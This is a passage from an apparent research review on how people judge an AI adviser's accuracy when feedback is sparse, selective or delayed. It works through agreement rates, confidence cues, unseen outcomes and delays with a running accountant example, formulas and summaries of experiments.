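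The design also removed a cue that people would ordinarily have, which is how often an assistant agrees with them. Every participant had been right about two of the first four questions and wrong about two, and every assistant agreed with them exactly twice. An assistant that was always right therefore had the same record of agreement as one that was always wrong.

### How much agreement reveals

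Judging an adviser by how often its answers match one's own is called the agreement cue. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, so that the user's being wrong makes the AI no more likely to be wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the chance of agreement, *A*, as

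*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

Solving for the AI's accuracy gives

*a* = (*A* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose the accountant asks only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a client may deduct an expense, and would answer 70% of them correctly herself. If the AI is right 90% of the time on wages, it will agree with her on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of those questions. If it is right 60% of the time on foreign income, it will agree with her on 54%. If she knows her own accuracy, she can calculate the AI's accuracy on wages from the agreement rate, as (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 90%. If she instead treats the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy, she will underrate the AI on both topics and think its accuracy differs between them by 12 percentage points, when it differs by 30.

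A smaller gap takes more answers to detect. By the earlier formula for comparing two accuracies, she would need about 29 checked answers of each type to tell 90% accuracy from 60%, but about 257 unchecked answers of each type to tell 66% agreement from 54%.

When *p* is 0.5, agreement carries no information about the AI's accuracy, because the chance of agreement is 0.5 × *a* + 0.5 × (1 − *a*) = 0.5 whatever the value of *a*. The participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were in this position. If they went by agreement, the formula predicts the lack of any effect without feedback, and the result doesn't show how well they would have done on a subject they knew. When *p* is below 0.5, agreement is misleading, because the AI that agrees more often is the less accurate one.

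These results hold only if the AI's errors are independent of the accountant's. If she judged an AI by how often it agreed with her, one that copied her answers would seem perfect, even though it was right only 70% of the time. An AI that was always right would agree with her only 70% of the time, so she would think it no better than herself.

If she put 100% agreement into the formula, she would get an accuracy of 175%, which is impossible, so she could tell that the errors were not independent. If the errors overlapped less, the result could be a plausible accuracy, and she would not notice the problem. Without assuming independence, she can conclude only that the AI's accuracy differs from her own by no more than the share of questions on which they disagree. If she is right 70% of the time and they agree on 80% of questions, the AI could be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time.

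An AI and its users seem likely to make some of the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people who follow the same news and rely on the same rules of thumb tend to err in the same ways. An AI that learned from human writing may have picked up its users' misconceptions, and training it to win their approval could make it share more of them.

Agreement is more informative when a question has many possible answers. If the accountant and the AI each calculate the tax due to the nearest cent, two independent mistakes will rarely produce the same figure, so nearly every match means that both are right. The chance of a match is then about *p* × *a*, which depends on the AI's accuracy even when *p* is 0.5. The two can still agree on a wrong figure if they both misread the same rule.

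### Giving more weight to confident answers

People can learn more from whether an adviser agrees with them if they consider how sure they were of their own answer. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer to a question with two possible answers can reason that an adviser who disagrees has a 20% chance of being right. For someone who is 55% sure, disagreement is hardly evidence against the adviser. Suppose the accountant looks only at questions she feels sure about, and gets 90% of those right. The AI will agree with her on 82% of such questions about wages and 58% of those about foreign income, and she can tell the two rates apart after about 53 questions of each kind.

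Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people reason like this. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, judged which held more and said how confident they were. They then heard a recorded adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time on their own. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

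In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants without feedback changed their answers more in response to the accurate advisers than the inaccurate ones, and the researchers detected no difference between participants with and without feedback. With only 23 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. But the result shows people can learn something about an adviser without seeing the correct answers, at least when they encounter each adviser 100 times.

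The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement by having some advisers share the participants' mistakes. One adviser agreed with participants 80% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, and another agreed 60% of the time and was right 80% of the time. When participants without feedback rated their trust in the advisers, they favoured those who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy did affect how far an adviser moved their answers, though agreement had a larger effect. The adviser with high agreement and low accuracy was slightly more likely to agree when the participant was wrong (83%) than when the participant was right (79%), so its agreement was slight evidence against the participant's answer.

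Even participants who received feedback gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them, although accuracy had a much stronger effect on their ratings.

In the third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung gave 48 people three advisers who were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often. The advisers differed in which of the participants' correct answers they agreed with. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed with them most when they were already sure, although that adviser's lead over one of the other two could have been due to chance. With feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed with them most when they were unsure, which is when confirmation is most useful. Giving more weight to confident answers can therefore help people find accurate advisers, but it can also lead them to prefer one who repeats what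 they already believe.

The effect could spread through a group. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a population split into two equally accurate halves with opposite biases. The less often its members learned the true answer, the more they tended to trust others who shared their bias.

### Agreement with a machine-learning model

The advisers in those experiments had human faces and voices. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people treat a machine the same way. Their three experiments predate today's conversational assistants. The model only predicted whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again, and it gave no reasons for its prediction.

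In the first experiment, 301 people each made 20 predictions about couples. For each couple, most people in an earlier test had confidently given the same answer. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. Lu and Yin set the model to agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these couples, but kept it right on 70% of them in every version. Everyone then made ten harder predictions, for which the model gave every participant the same advice. Nobody learned whether any prediction was right.

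People who had seen the most agreement relied on the model more in the last ten predictions than those who had seen the least. When the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer more often, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They also considered it more accurate, competent and understandable, although all three versions had been equally accurate.

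The version with 100% agreement was the copying AI from the accountant's example. It always gave the majority's answer, which was right for 14 of the 20 couples. The version with 40% agreement was right for the six couples most people got wrong, but wrong for six that most people got right. Someone who could tell these two groups of six apart could have learned a good deal from this version and nothing from the copy, but participants preferred the copy.

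In the second experiment, 466 people learned after 20 predictions that the model had got either 50% or 80% of them right. Its accuracy then affected how much they relied on it, and earlier agreement had no significant overall effect. Those who saw that the model was 80% accurate still thought better of it if it had often agreed with them, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest this is because people who often disagreed with a model and then learn that it was usually right have reason to doubt their own judgment. Publishing a system's overall accuracy may therefore make people's reliance on it depend less on whether it agrees with them, but the accountant could not learn from a single figure that her AI does worse on foreign income than on wages.

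The third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model, again without feedback. Confident disagreement lowered reliance among people who had agreed with the model mainly on cases they felt sure about, but had no detectable effect among those who had agreed with it mainly on cases they felt unsure about. The finding is tentative because Lu and Yin had to exclude about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable. But it raises the possibility that people who feel unsure about most cases will overlook a model's mistakes even on the few where they know better.

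### Advisers who sound sure

An adviser's own confidence is the easiest cue to use, because the user doesn't need an opinion to compare it with. It is often a reasonable cue, since more confident people tend to be more accurate, though the link can be weak. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) examined what happens when an adviser's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

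In their first study, 184 people, most of them students, guessed the weights of strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be correct. The adviser's stated confidence averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. On the first five photographs the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the person's true weight each time. With this feedback, confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but advisers who were confident and wrong got low ratings.

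In the second study, feedback was either unavailable or costly. Confident advisers were then influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's past performance when the adviser was more confident. Overconfidence therefore both persuaded people and discouraged them from making the check that would have exposed it.

The advisers in these studies were presented as people, but Li and Steyvers's participants also initially assumed that an AI's more confident answers were better. An accountant who can check her AI's answers only by looking them up herself will probably check the hesitant ones and accept the confident ones. If the AI is overconfident, she will miss the mistakes in the answers she accepts.

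### When people can judge an adviser unaided

Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people could learn something even when they never saw the right answers, which is partly why Jones and colleagues had expected their own participants to do so. In the 2000 study, participants guessed the years of historical events and received an adviser's guess with a range around it. A very wide range would have shown that the adviser was unsure, and a date of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution would have shown ignorance. A close guess might have helped the participant remember the date. A choice between two answers provides much less information, and an assistant that can argue its case may be able to persuade people to accept an answer that looks implausible.

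People seem able to judge advice unaided when they know enough about the subject and do not share the adviser's errors. Both conditions held in the first experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, where people were right 70% of the time and the advisers' mistakes were independent of theirs. The students who got 49% of the reasoning questions right did not know enough, and in the speed-dating experiment one version of the model made all the majority's mistakes.

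Knowledge helps people interpret agreement, and it also helps them resist false arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations, across all four experiments, in which people could not tell from the assistant's record whether it was now telling the truth. The assistant was more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood, by about one percentage point when people were 50% sure of their own answer and by about 17 points when they were 90% sure.

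But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, so the figure would be lower for most subjects. Still, someone with many confident misconceptions will rate an AI lower for correctly contradicting them. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

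Users could test their own judgment by answering old questions whose answers are known, as Lu and Yin recommend. This would give the accountant a value for *p* in the formula. But the test is itself a form of feedback, on her though not on the AI, and it would not show whether she and the AI make the same mistakes.

She is also most likely to want an AI's help where her own knowledge is weakest. Suppose she would answer only 55% of yes-or-no questions about foreign income correctly. An AI that was right 90% of the time would agree with her on 54% of them, and one that was right 60% of the time would agree with her on 51%. She would need to ask each one roughly 4,300 questions to tell them apart by how often they agreed with her.

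## Outcomes seen for only some decisions

People who use AI at work usually learn only some outcomes, and their own decisions partly determine which ones. Even if every outcome they see is reported accurately, this selective feedback can give them the wrong idea of the AI.

### The applicants nobody hired

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, tried to explain why people have so much confidence in judgments that research had found to be poor. Part of their explanation is that people see only the outcomes of the actions they choose. An employer learns how the people she hired turned out, but not how the applicants she rejected would have done. She needs to know both to evaluate her selection rule, because the rule is useful only if the people it picks do better than the rest would have.

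A high success rate among the people an employer hires can have causes other than her good judgment. The two psychologists' later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), lists three: the share of applicants who would do well anyway, the share she hires, and the effect of being hired. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them would do well. Hiring at random would give her about 50 good employees. If she hires the 100 with the best interview scores, and those scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with later performance, she will get about 71 (assuming that both follow a bell curve). If the firm's training then helps half of the other 29 do well, about 85 of her 100 hires succeed.

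She will probably conclude that she is an excellent judge of people. But she also turned away 900 applicants, of whom about 429 would have done well even without the training. Einhorn and Hogarth modeled this process formally and found a wide range of conditions in which people can learn and keep too much confidence in poor judgment. They also note that people tend to remember how often something happened and neglect how often it did not, which makes the 85 successes look even better.

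The employer could test her rule by hiring some applicants with low scores, but that might be expensive. Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the dilemma with a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. He sees every customer's tip, but not what that customer would have tipped for different service. To find out whether he can predict tips, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well. If his judgment is good, the experiment will cost him money, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand the dilemma would necessarily choose to learn. The accountant faces a smaller version of the dilemma, because looking up an answer she has decided to reject takes time she could spend on the next client.

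### Cases the AI did not flag

An AI's output can also determine which outcomes people see. Suppose a company has an AI search 1,000 expense claims, of which 100 break the rules. The accountant examines every claim the AI flags, learns whether it breaks the rules, and pays the rest without checking them. The AI's *sensitivity* is the share of rule-breaking claims it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of proper claims it does not flag. The table compares three systems she might use.

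| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad claims flagged | Proper claims flagged | Flags that are right | Bad claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 95% | 70 | 45 | 61% | 30 |
| Second | 95% | 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 5 |
| Third | 40% | 99% | 40 | 9 | 82% | 60 |

The first system misses six times as many bad claims as the second, but the accountant sees only that 61% of its flags are right, compared with 68% of the second's. She would need about 730 flags from each system to detect that difference, according to the earlier formula for comparing two accuracies, and getting that many would mean running more than 5,000 claims through each. The third system looks the best to her even though it misses the most bad claims.

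She could estimate the misses if she knew from another source how many bad claims to expect. If a full inspection last year found that 10% of claims broke the rules, she should expect about 100 bad claims. The first system found 70, so it probably missed about 30. Without that figure, she couldn't tell from her records whether the system had missed some bad claims or had caught them all because there were only 70.

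People may also look less carefully at whatever an AI leaves out. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians diagnosing the causes of respiratory failure with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from bad advice, but clinicians missed more of the conditions patients had. They knew when the AI had withheld a prediction but did not behave as they would have without an AI, possibly because the causes it did mention came to mind more easily. The harm appeared among clinicians new to AI but not among those with experience of it. The experiment varied the advice, not the feedback, but it suggests that a new user would be less likely to notice a miss unaided.

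### The hot stove effect

Users can also cut off their own feedback by giving up on an AI. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. They explored whether learning from experience could produce the caution and resistance to change that researchers often attribute to people's character or an organisation's culture.

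Suppose 1,000 people try an AI that is right 80% of the time, and each of them stops using it if at least two of its first three answers are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so about 104 people stop. They have seen it be right at most a third of the time, and because they no longer use it, they see no more answers that could correct their estimate. The other 896 keep using it, and after 100 answers they estimate its accuracy at 80% on average. Everyone has counted correctly, but the average estimate across all 1,000 people is 75%, which is five points too low.

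The opposite mistake, keeping an AI that should be dropped, is easier to correct. If the AI were right only half the time, about 500 of the 1,000 people would keep it after three answers, but they would go on seeing its errors and could drop it later. People who wrongly dropped the better AI no longer see its answers, so they can't learn from them that they were wrong. If the accountant, who gets 70% of answers right by herself, drops an AI that gets 80% right, she gets ten fewer correct answers in every hundred for as long as she stays away.

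Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias can arise when people try something less often after a bad start, even if they don't abandon it completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs at random from a bell curve centred on zero. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. After a first average of +1, the ten extra draws typically pull the overall average down to 2/12, or 0.17. After a first average of −1, the single extra draw typically leaves it at −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts affect the final estimate more.

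Let *k* be the number of payoffs in the first round, *h* the number of further draws after a positive start, *l* the number after a negative one, and σ the standard deviation of the payoffs. The average error in the final estimate is then

−σ√*k* × (*h* − *l*) / [√(2π) × (*k* + *l*) × (*k* + *h*)]

With *k* = 2, *h* = 10, *l* = 1 and σ = 1, this comes to −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an estimate below zero. The error is larger when payoffs vary more. It disappears when *h* = *l*, because the amount of evidence then no longer depends on the first impression.

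A learner who follows Bayes's rule gives less weight to small samples, which removes the bias on average. But Denrell shows that if such learners take more samples after a good start, most will still underestimate the option they are sampling, at least when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves. They get enough new evidence to revise a high estimate after a good start, but little to revise a low one after a bad start. A minority overestimate by enough to balance the average. Stopping early can also be sensible, because each further try takes time and the first few may show that something else is much better. Some people who distrust a good AI may therefore have made a reasonable decision and been unlucky.

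Denrell notes that experiments support the hot stove effect in individuals, and that psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. A person finds out whether a stranger deserves trust only by trusting the stranger. The effect can also spread through reviews, because people avoid badly reviewed products and so do not write the better reviews that would correct the average. Judgments of AI systems may be especially prone to the effect because developers keep improving the systems, and someone who gave up on an early version will not see that the errors have become rarer.

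The effect disappears if the user can still see both the AI's advice and the outcome after they stop following it. Li and Steyvers's participants learned whether the AI was right even when they had judged it to be wrong, so early errors did not stop them from getting more evidence. An investor who ignores an AI's daily forecast, but still sees it each morning and the share price each afternoon, would also keep learning. If the 104 people who stopped using the AI had seen its next 97 answers checked, their average estimate would have risen from 31% to about 79%.

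### Answers accepted without checking

Users who trust an AI can have the opposite problem. They may stop checking its answers, so they use it every day without finding out about its errors. Imagine 1,000 accountants who ask an AI about foreign income, on which it is right 60% of the time. They check the first three answers and stop checking if all three are right, which will happen to about 216 of them (0.6³ = 21.6%). Having seen only right answers, these accountants think the AI is always right, and they will not recognise the mistakes in 40% of its later answers. If the others keep checking until they have seen 100 answers, the average estimate of the AI's accuracy across all 1,000 accountants will be 68%, eight points too high.

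Denrell's formula also covers this case. When people gather more evidence after a bad start than after a good one, *h* is smaller than *l* and the average error becomes positive. An accountant can face both traps at once. If she drops the AI after two or more errors in three answers, and stops checking after three right answers, she keeps learning only if she sees exactly one error. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the chance of that is 43%.

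Using the AI for longer may not help her if she does not check it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that, among participants without feedback, the advantage of true arguments over false ones did not grow from one conversation to the next. It would have grown if people had been learning which assistants to trust.

### How people fill in unseen outcomes

Experiments suggest that people often fill in the outcomes they have not seen, whereas these calculations assume that people ignore them. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested whether selective feedback leads to bad decisions, as is commonly feared. Participants performed no worse after learning from selective and biased feedback. What they learned was partly a record of the outcomes they had seen and partly a reconstruction based on their general knowledge of the task.

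*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, a follow-up with three experiments, supports a more specific account, in which people who do not see an outcome tend to store the one they consider most likely. This held whether the feedback depended on the participant's decision or on the outcome. An employer who rejects an applicant she expects to fail would therefore remember the case much as if she had seen the applicant fail.

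Guessing the missing outcomes can help or harm, depending on how good the guesses are. Suppose the accountant gets 100 answers from an AI that is right on 80 of them. She uses 80 answers and later learns which were right, but she never finds out about the 20 she rejects.

| How well she chooses what to reject | Right answers among the 80 she used | Right answers among the 20 she rejected | Her estimate if she ignores the rejected answers | Her estimate if she counts them all as wrong |
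|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well | 72 | 8 | 90% | 72% |
| No better than chance | 64 | 16 | 80% | 64% |

If she is fairly good at spotting wrong answers, counting all the rejected ones as wrong makes her estimate slightly more accurate, eight points too low instead of ten points too high. If she rejects answers at random, the same habit makes her estimate 16 points too low, whereas ignoring the rejected answers would have given the correct figure. She would also remember catching the AI in 20 mistakes, although it was right in 16 of those cases. Assuming that rejected answers were wrong could then sustain the unjustified confidence that Einhorn and Hogarth described.

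Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give a more pessimistic account of incomplete feedback, based partly on their own experiments about retail demand. A shop manager with leftover stock knows exactly how much customers wanted, but one who sells out knows only that they wanted at least that much. If demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units and the manager stocks 100, average sales will be about 93. If the manager mistakes that average for demand and orders 93 next time, average sales will fall to about 89. Participants underestimated demand even when they had training in managing supplies and an incentive to be accurate.

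A similar problem affects judgments of ability. Hogarth and colleagues note that managers notice when an employee falls short, but rarely see how much more the employee could have done after finishing the assigned work. Someone who gives an AI only ten-minute tasks will learn how often it fails at them, but not whether it could do a day's work.

The two sets of findings may differ because the tasks hide different kinds of information. When an outcome can only be a success or a failure, a sensible guess is often right. Unmet demand could be any amount, and it is easy to use the sales figure instead. Hogarth and colleagues also think that people's ability to correct for missing cases depends largely on what they know is missing.

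Good guesses about individual cases can still hide rare errors. In the screening example, the first system flags 115 claims and leaves 885, of which 855 are proper and 30 are bad. Any one of these 885 is most likely proper. If the accountant remembers each of them as proper, she will be right about 97% of them but will have counted none of the AI's 30 misses.

### Why researchers have trouble scoring the AI

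Researchers who want to compare an AI with human decision-makers face the same gap. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call it the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. In their bail example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Researchers can see whether the defendant returns to court only if the judge grants release.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them, or 15%, fail to return to court. An AI would also have released 700, but not all the same people. The judges released 600 of the people the AI would have released, and 72 of those failed to return. The judges jailed the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have returned. If all 100 had returned, the AI's failure rate would be 72 out of 700, or about 10%. If none had, it would be 172 out of 700, or about 25%. The judges' 15% lies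 between these rates, so the records can't show whether the judges or the AI would have the lower failure rate.

Researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. However, the judges may have acted on something unrecorded, such as how a defendant behaved in court. The jailed defendants were riskier than their files suggest if the judges had good reason for caution, but they may have been no riskier than the released defendants if the judges were prejudiced.

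*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections assume every kind of person has some chance of appearing among the cases with known outcomes. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, researchers cannot assess how accurate either the judges or the AI would be on those defendants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs this assumption to derive exact results, and it also assumes that the recorded information accounts for whose outcomes are missing. When judges may have used unrecorded information, it derives a range of possible results, and only for certain error measures.

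The records are more useful when the AI is stricter than the people it might replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes seeing this as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When loan officers had approved an application that the AI would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. When they had refused one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan to record. Lenders can see the money they lose on a bad loan, but nobody sees the mistake when they refuse someone who would have repaid, which mainly harms the applicant.

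A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse a design that randomises whether the human decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. They apply this analysis to their own trial of a tool for assessing defendants before trial. For example, suppose loan officers decide on 1,000 applications without an AI and another 1,000 with one. Without the AI, they approve 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid and 60 are not. With it, they approve 650, of which 595 are repaid and 55 are not.

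Because the applications were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. Nobody knows that number, but the officers approved 55 more of these people with the AI than without it, so they must have wrongly refused about 55 fewer. They also made five fewer bad loans. The trial therefore shows that the AI helped the officers, even though nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. The calculation assumes that a borrower's chance of repaying does not depend on how the officer reached the decision.

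The trial does not show exactly how well the AI would do alone, because it might approve people whom the officers refused in both groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only give a range for its performance. D'Amour explains that combining the two groups gives a narrower range than comparing the AI with either group separately, since each group can reveal outcomes that the other does not. The lender could narrow the range further by approving a random sample of the applications that its officers would refuse, though some of those borrowers would default.

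## Outcomes that come late or have many causes

A user can learn about an AI from an outcome only if they can connect the outcome with the AI's advice. This is easy when each answer has its own immediate result, but harder when the result comes months later or depends on many answers, several advisers and luck. In computer science, working out which earlier step deserves credit or blame for a result is called the credit-assignment problem. It arises when a program is learning to play a game and the only reward comes at the end.

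### One result for many answers

Suppose every tax return the accountant prepares uses one AI answer about wages and one about foreign income, and she learns only whether the whole return was correct. If the AI is right 90% of the time on wages and 60% on foreign income, and its errors are independent, 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the returns will be correct. After thousands of returns, she will know that figure precisely. But an AI that was right 60% of the time on wages and 90% on foreign income would also produce 54%, as would one that was right about 73% of the time on both. She can't find out which AI she has from more returns of the same kind. She needs some returns that use only one of the answers, or an inspector who tells her which line was wrong.

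She also learns less about any single answer from a failed return when the return uses many of them. With ten answers, each 90% likely to be right, 65% of returns will contain at least one mistake. In those returns, a particular answer has about a 15% chance of being wrong (0.10 / 0.65), compared with 10% before she knew the return had failed. If she blames one of the ten at random, she will blame a correct answer about 85% of the time.

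*Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* describes how organisations partly overcome this problem by gradually learning to credit choices that lead to intermediate steps towards the goal, without waiting for the final result. The accountant could do the same by asking a senior colleague to review each answer before she files the return, provided the colleague's opinion is a good guide to the inspector's.

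### Two AI advisers in a naval game

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people assign blame when they have two AI advisers. In each game, the participant commanded an aircraft carrier with five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI recommended how many aircraft should defend the carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The participant had 30 seconds to decide. The final score depended on the damage to both carriers. Thirty video game players took part, and the analysis covers six games from each of 26 participants.

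Neither adviser was ideal. The defence AI favoured sending several aircraft as soon as enemies arrived, but participants scored higher when they sent defenders later and gradually. The attack AI favoured attacking early, but timing affected the score less in attack. A participant who had just lost therefore had more to gain from overriding the defence AI than the attack AI.

Many participants changed the attack instead. After a game with a displayed score of zero, those who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their timing. Participants became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins, but the difference was not detectable when smaller wins and losses were included. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people struggled to see which decisions had caused a loss and blamed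 the wrong adviser.

The evidence that people changed the wrong thing is better than the evidence about blame. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from the participants' moves. After each game, they also asked participants how much they trusted each adviser, but they did not analyse the answers. Someone who loses badly may hold back attackers as a reserve without thinking any worse of the attack AI, and Parakh and Feigh suggest a similar explanation.

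The games also varied in difficulty. Participants had fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores tended to be higher. Participants who judged the advisers by score alone could easily have preferred the poorly trained ones.

The 26 participants played six games each, which gives at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, and pairs from the same person are not independent. The estimates for attack timing imply average counts of one to about six in each category, so a few people playing differently could have changed the result. The experiment suggests that people can draw the wrong lesson from a loss when two advisers contributed to it, but it can't show how common the mistake is or whether people would stop making it after 50 games.

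### Judging advice by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision, or the advice behind it, by its result instead of by how good it was given the information available at the time. Suppose an AI advises an accountant's client to contest a $10,000 tax bill. Contesting it costs $2,000 and has a 60% chance of success. The client gains $4,000 on average, so the advice is good, but 40% of clients who follow such advice will lose. If the accountant has checked for herself that the chance was 60%, a loss gives her no reason to think worse of the AI.

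If she can't assess the advice herself, the result is usually only weak evidence of whether it was right. Suppose right advice turns out well 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. If she initially gave the advice a 50% chance of being right, one bad result should lower that to 40%. She would show outcome bias if she concluded that the advice was almost certainly wrong.

The same noise makes it much harder to learn how accurate the AI is. If it gives right advice 90% of the time on wages, then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the wage cases will turn out well. If it gives right advice 60% of the time on foreign income, 52% of those cases will. A 30-percentage-point difference in accuracy produces only a six-point difference in results. By the earlier formula for comparing two accuracies, she would need about 1,070 results of each type to detect the difference, compared with 29 if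 she could check whether the advice was right.

More generally, let *g* be the chance of a good result after right advice and *b* the chance after wrong advice. The difference in results is the difference in accuracy multiplied by *g* − *b*, and the number of results the accountant needs to detect it grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (*g* − *b*)². With only 20 results of each type, she would see worse results on wages than on foreign income nearly three times in ten, and might start relying on the AI for the wrong questions.

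### What delay does to learning

When outcomes come late, people have to make new decisions before seeing the results of earlier ones. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied how people cope with this in the Beer Distribution Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they order beer from the next business up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. The beer arrives several weeks later. Unsold beer costs 50 cents a case per week, and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customer demand rises only once, from four cases a week to eight.

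Sterman analysed the 11 games with the most reliable records, which had 44 players in total. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Players took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they kept ordering more to fix a shortage that their earlier orders would have fixed. Factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week, and the unwanted beer then piled up.

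Most players blamed the customers for the swings, and few suggested that their own orders had caused them. When Sterman asked players to sketch what customer demand had been, they typically drew it climbing to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing.

Someone adjusting their reliance on an AI could make a similar mistake. Suppose clients complain to the accountant eight weeks after she accepts a faulty answer. She notices a run of complaints and starts checking the AI's answers more carefully. The complaints continue for another eight weeks, because they concern answers she accepted before the change. If she forgets this, she may decide that checking doesn't help and stop using the AI just before the complaints would have dropped.

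People can make this error even when they have all the information. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) reports an experiment in which 49 students, scientists, economists and executives each managed the production capacity of a simulated economy. They played alone and without a time limit, and the screen showed every order still on its way. After a single 10% rise in demand, the average participant's score was 31 times worse than the best possible, or about 23 times worse excluding one extreme case. For 27 of the 49, Sterman found no reliable sign that they had taken the outstanding orders into account.

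People seem to handle delays better when they can watch them happen. Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* summarises earlier experiments in which participants directed units fighting a simulated forest fire. Participants learned to allow for the time units spent travelling and putting out the fire, but had considerable trouble when orders took effect late or reports came back late, possibly because they could see a unit crossing the map but had to infer the other delays.

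They handled even visible delays imprecisely. When ten students fought a series of fires, they sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires that needed one, and 4.2 to distant fires that needed four. The accountant's delays are harder to handle because she can't see a mistaken deduction on its way to an inspector.

Delay can also influence which option people prefer. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, 249 online participants ran a simulated service company for four rounds of 24 quarters. They could cut labour costs, which paid off quickly, or invest in better-paid and more capable staff, which cost money at first but was eventually 50% more profitable. Longer delays pushed participants towards cutting costs and lowered their final performance. Random variation in the results also lowered performance when delays were short, but did not detectably lower it when they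 were long. The statistical models explained only 3% to 7% of the differences between participants.

*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023), which seems to be the published version of this research, reports the same tendency among experienced managers. In the study, delay and uncertainty also led people to stick with the strategy they had believed in from the start. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, and did worse than other participants when those beliefs did not fit the task.

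These experiments were not about AI, but they suggest users will tend to favour a system whose benefits appear immediately. An accountant may come to prefer an AI that drafts a tax return in a minute over a slower one that makes fewer mistakes, if the mistakes only come to light three years later.

### When a new model arrives before the outcome

Sterman observed that in economic life, learning may take longer than a decision-maker stays in the job. With AI, the developer may also replace the adviser. An outcome helps the user judge a model directly only if it arrives while the model is still in use. If someone makes *d* decisions a week, the model stays in use for *M* weeks and each outcome takes *D* weeks, then only the decisions from the first *M* − *D* weeks will produce a lesson in time. The number of usable lessons is roughly

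*d* × (*M* − *D*)

or zero if *D* is at least as long as *M*. At five decisions a week, this gives the following numbers.

| Weeks until the outcome is known | Model in use for 13 weeks | Model in use for 26 weeks | Model in use for 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 125 | 255 |
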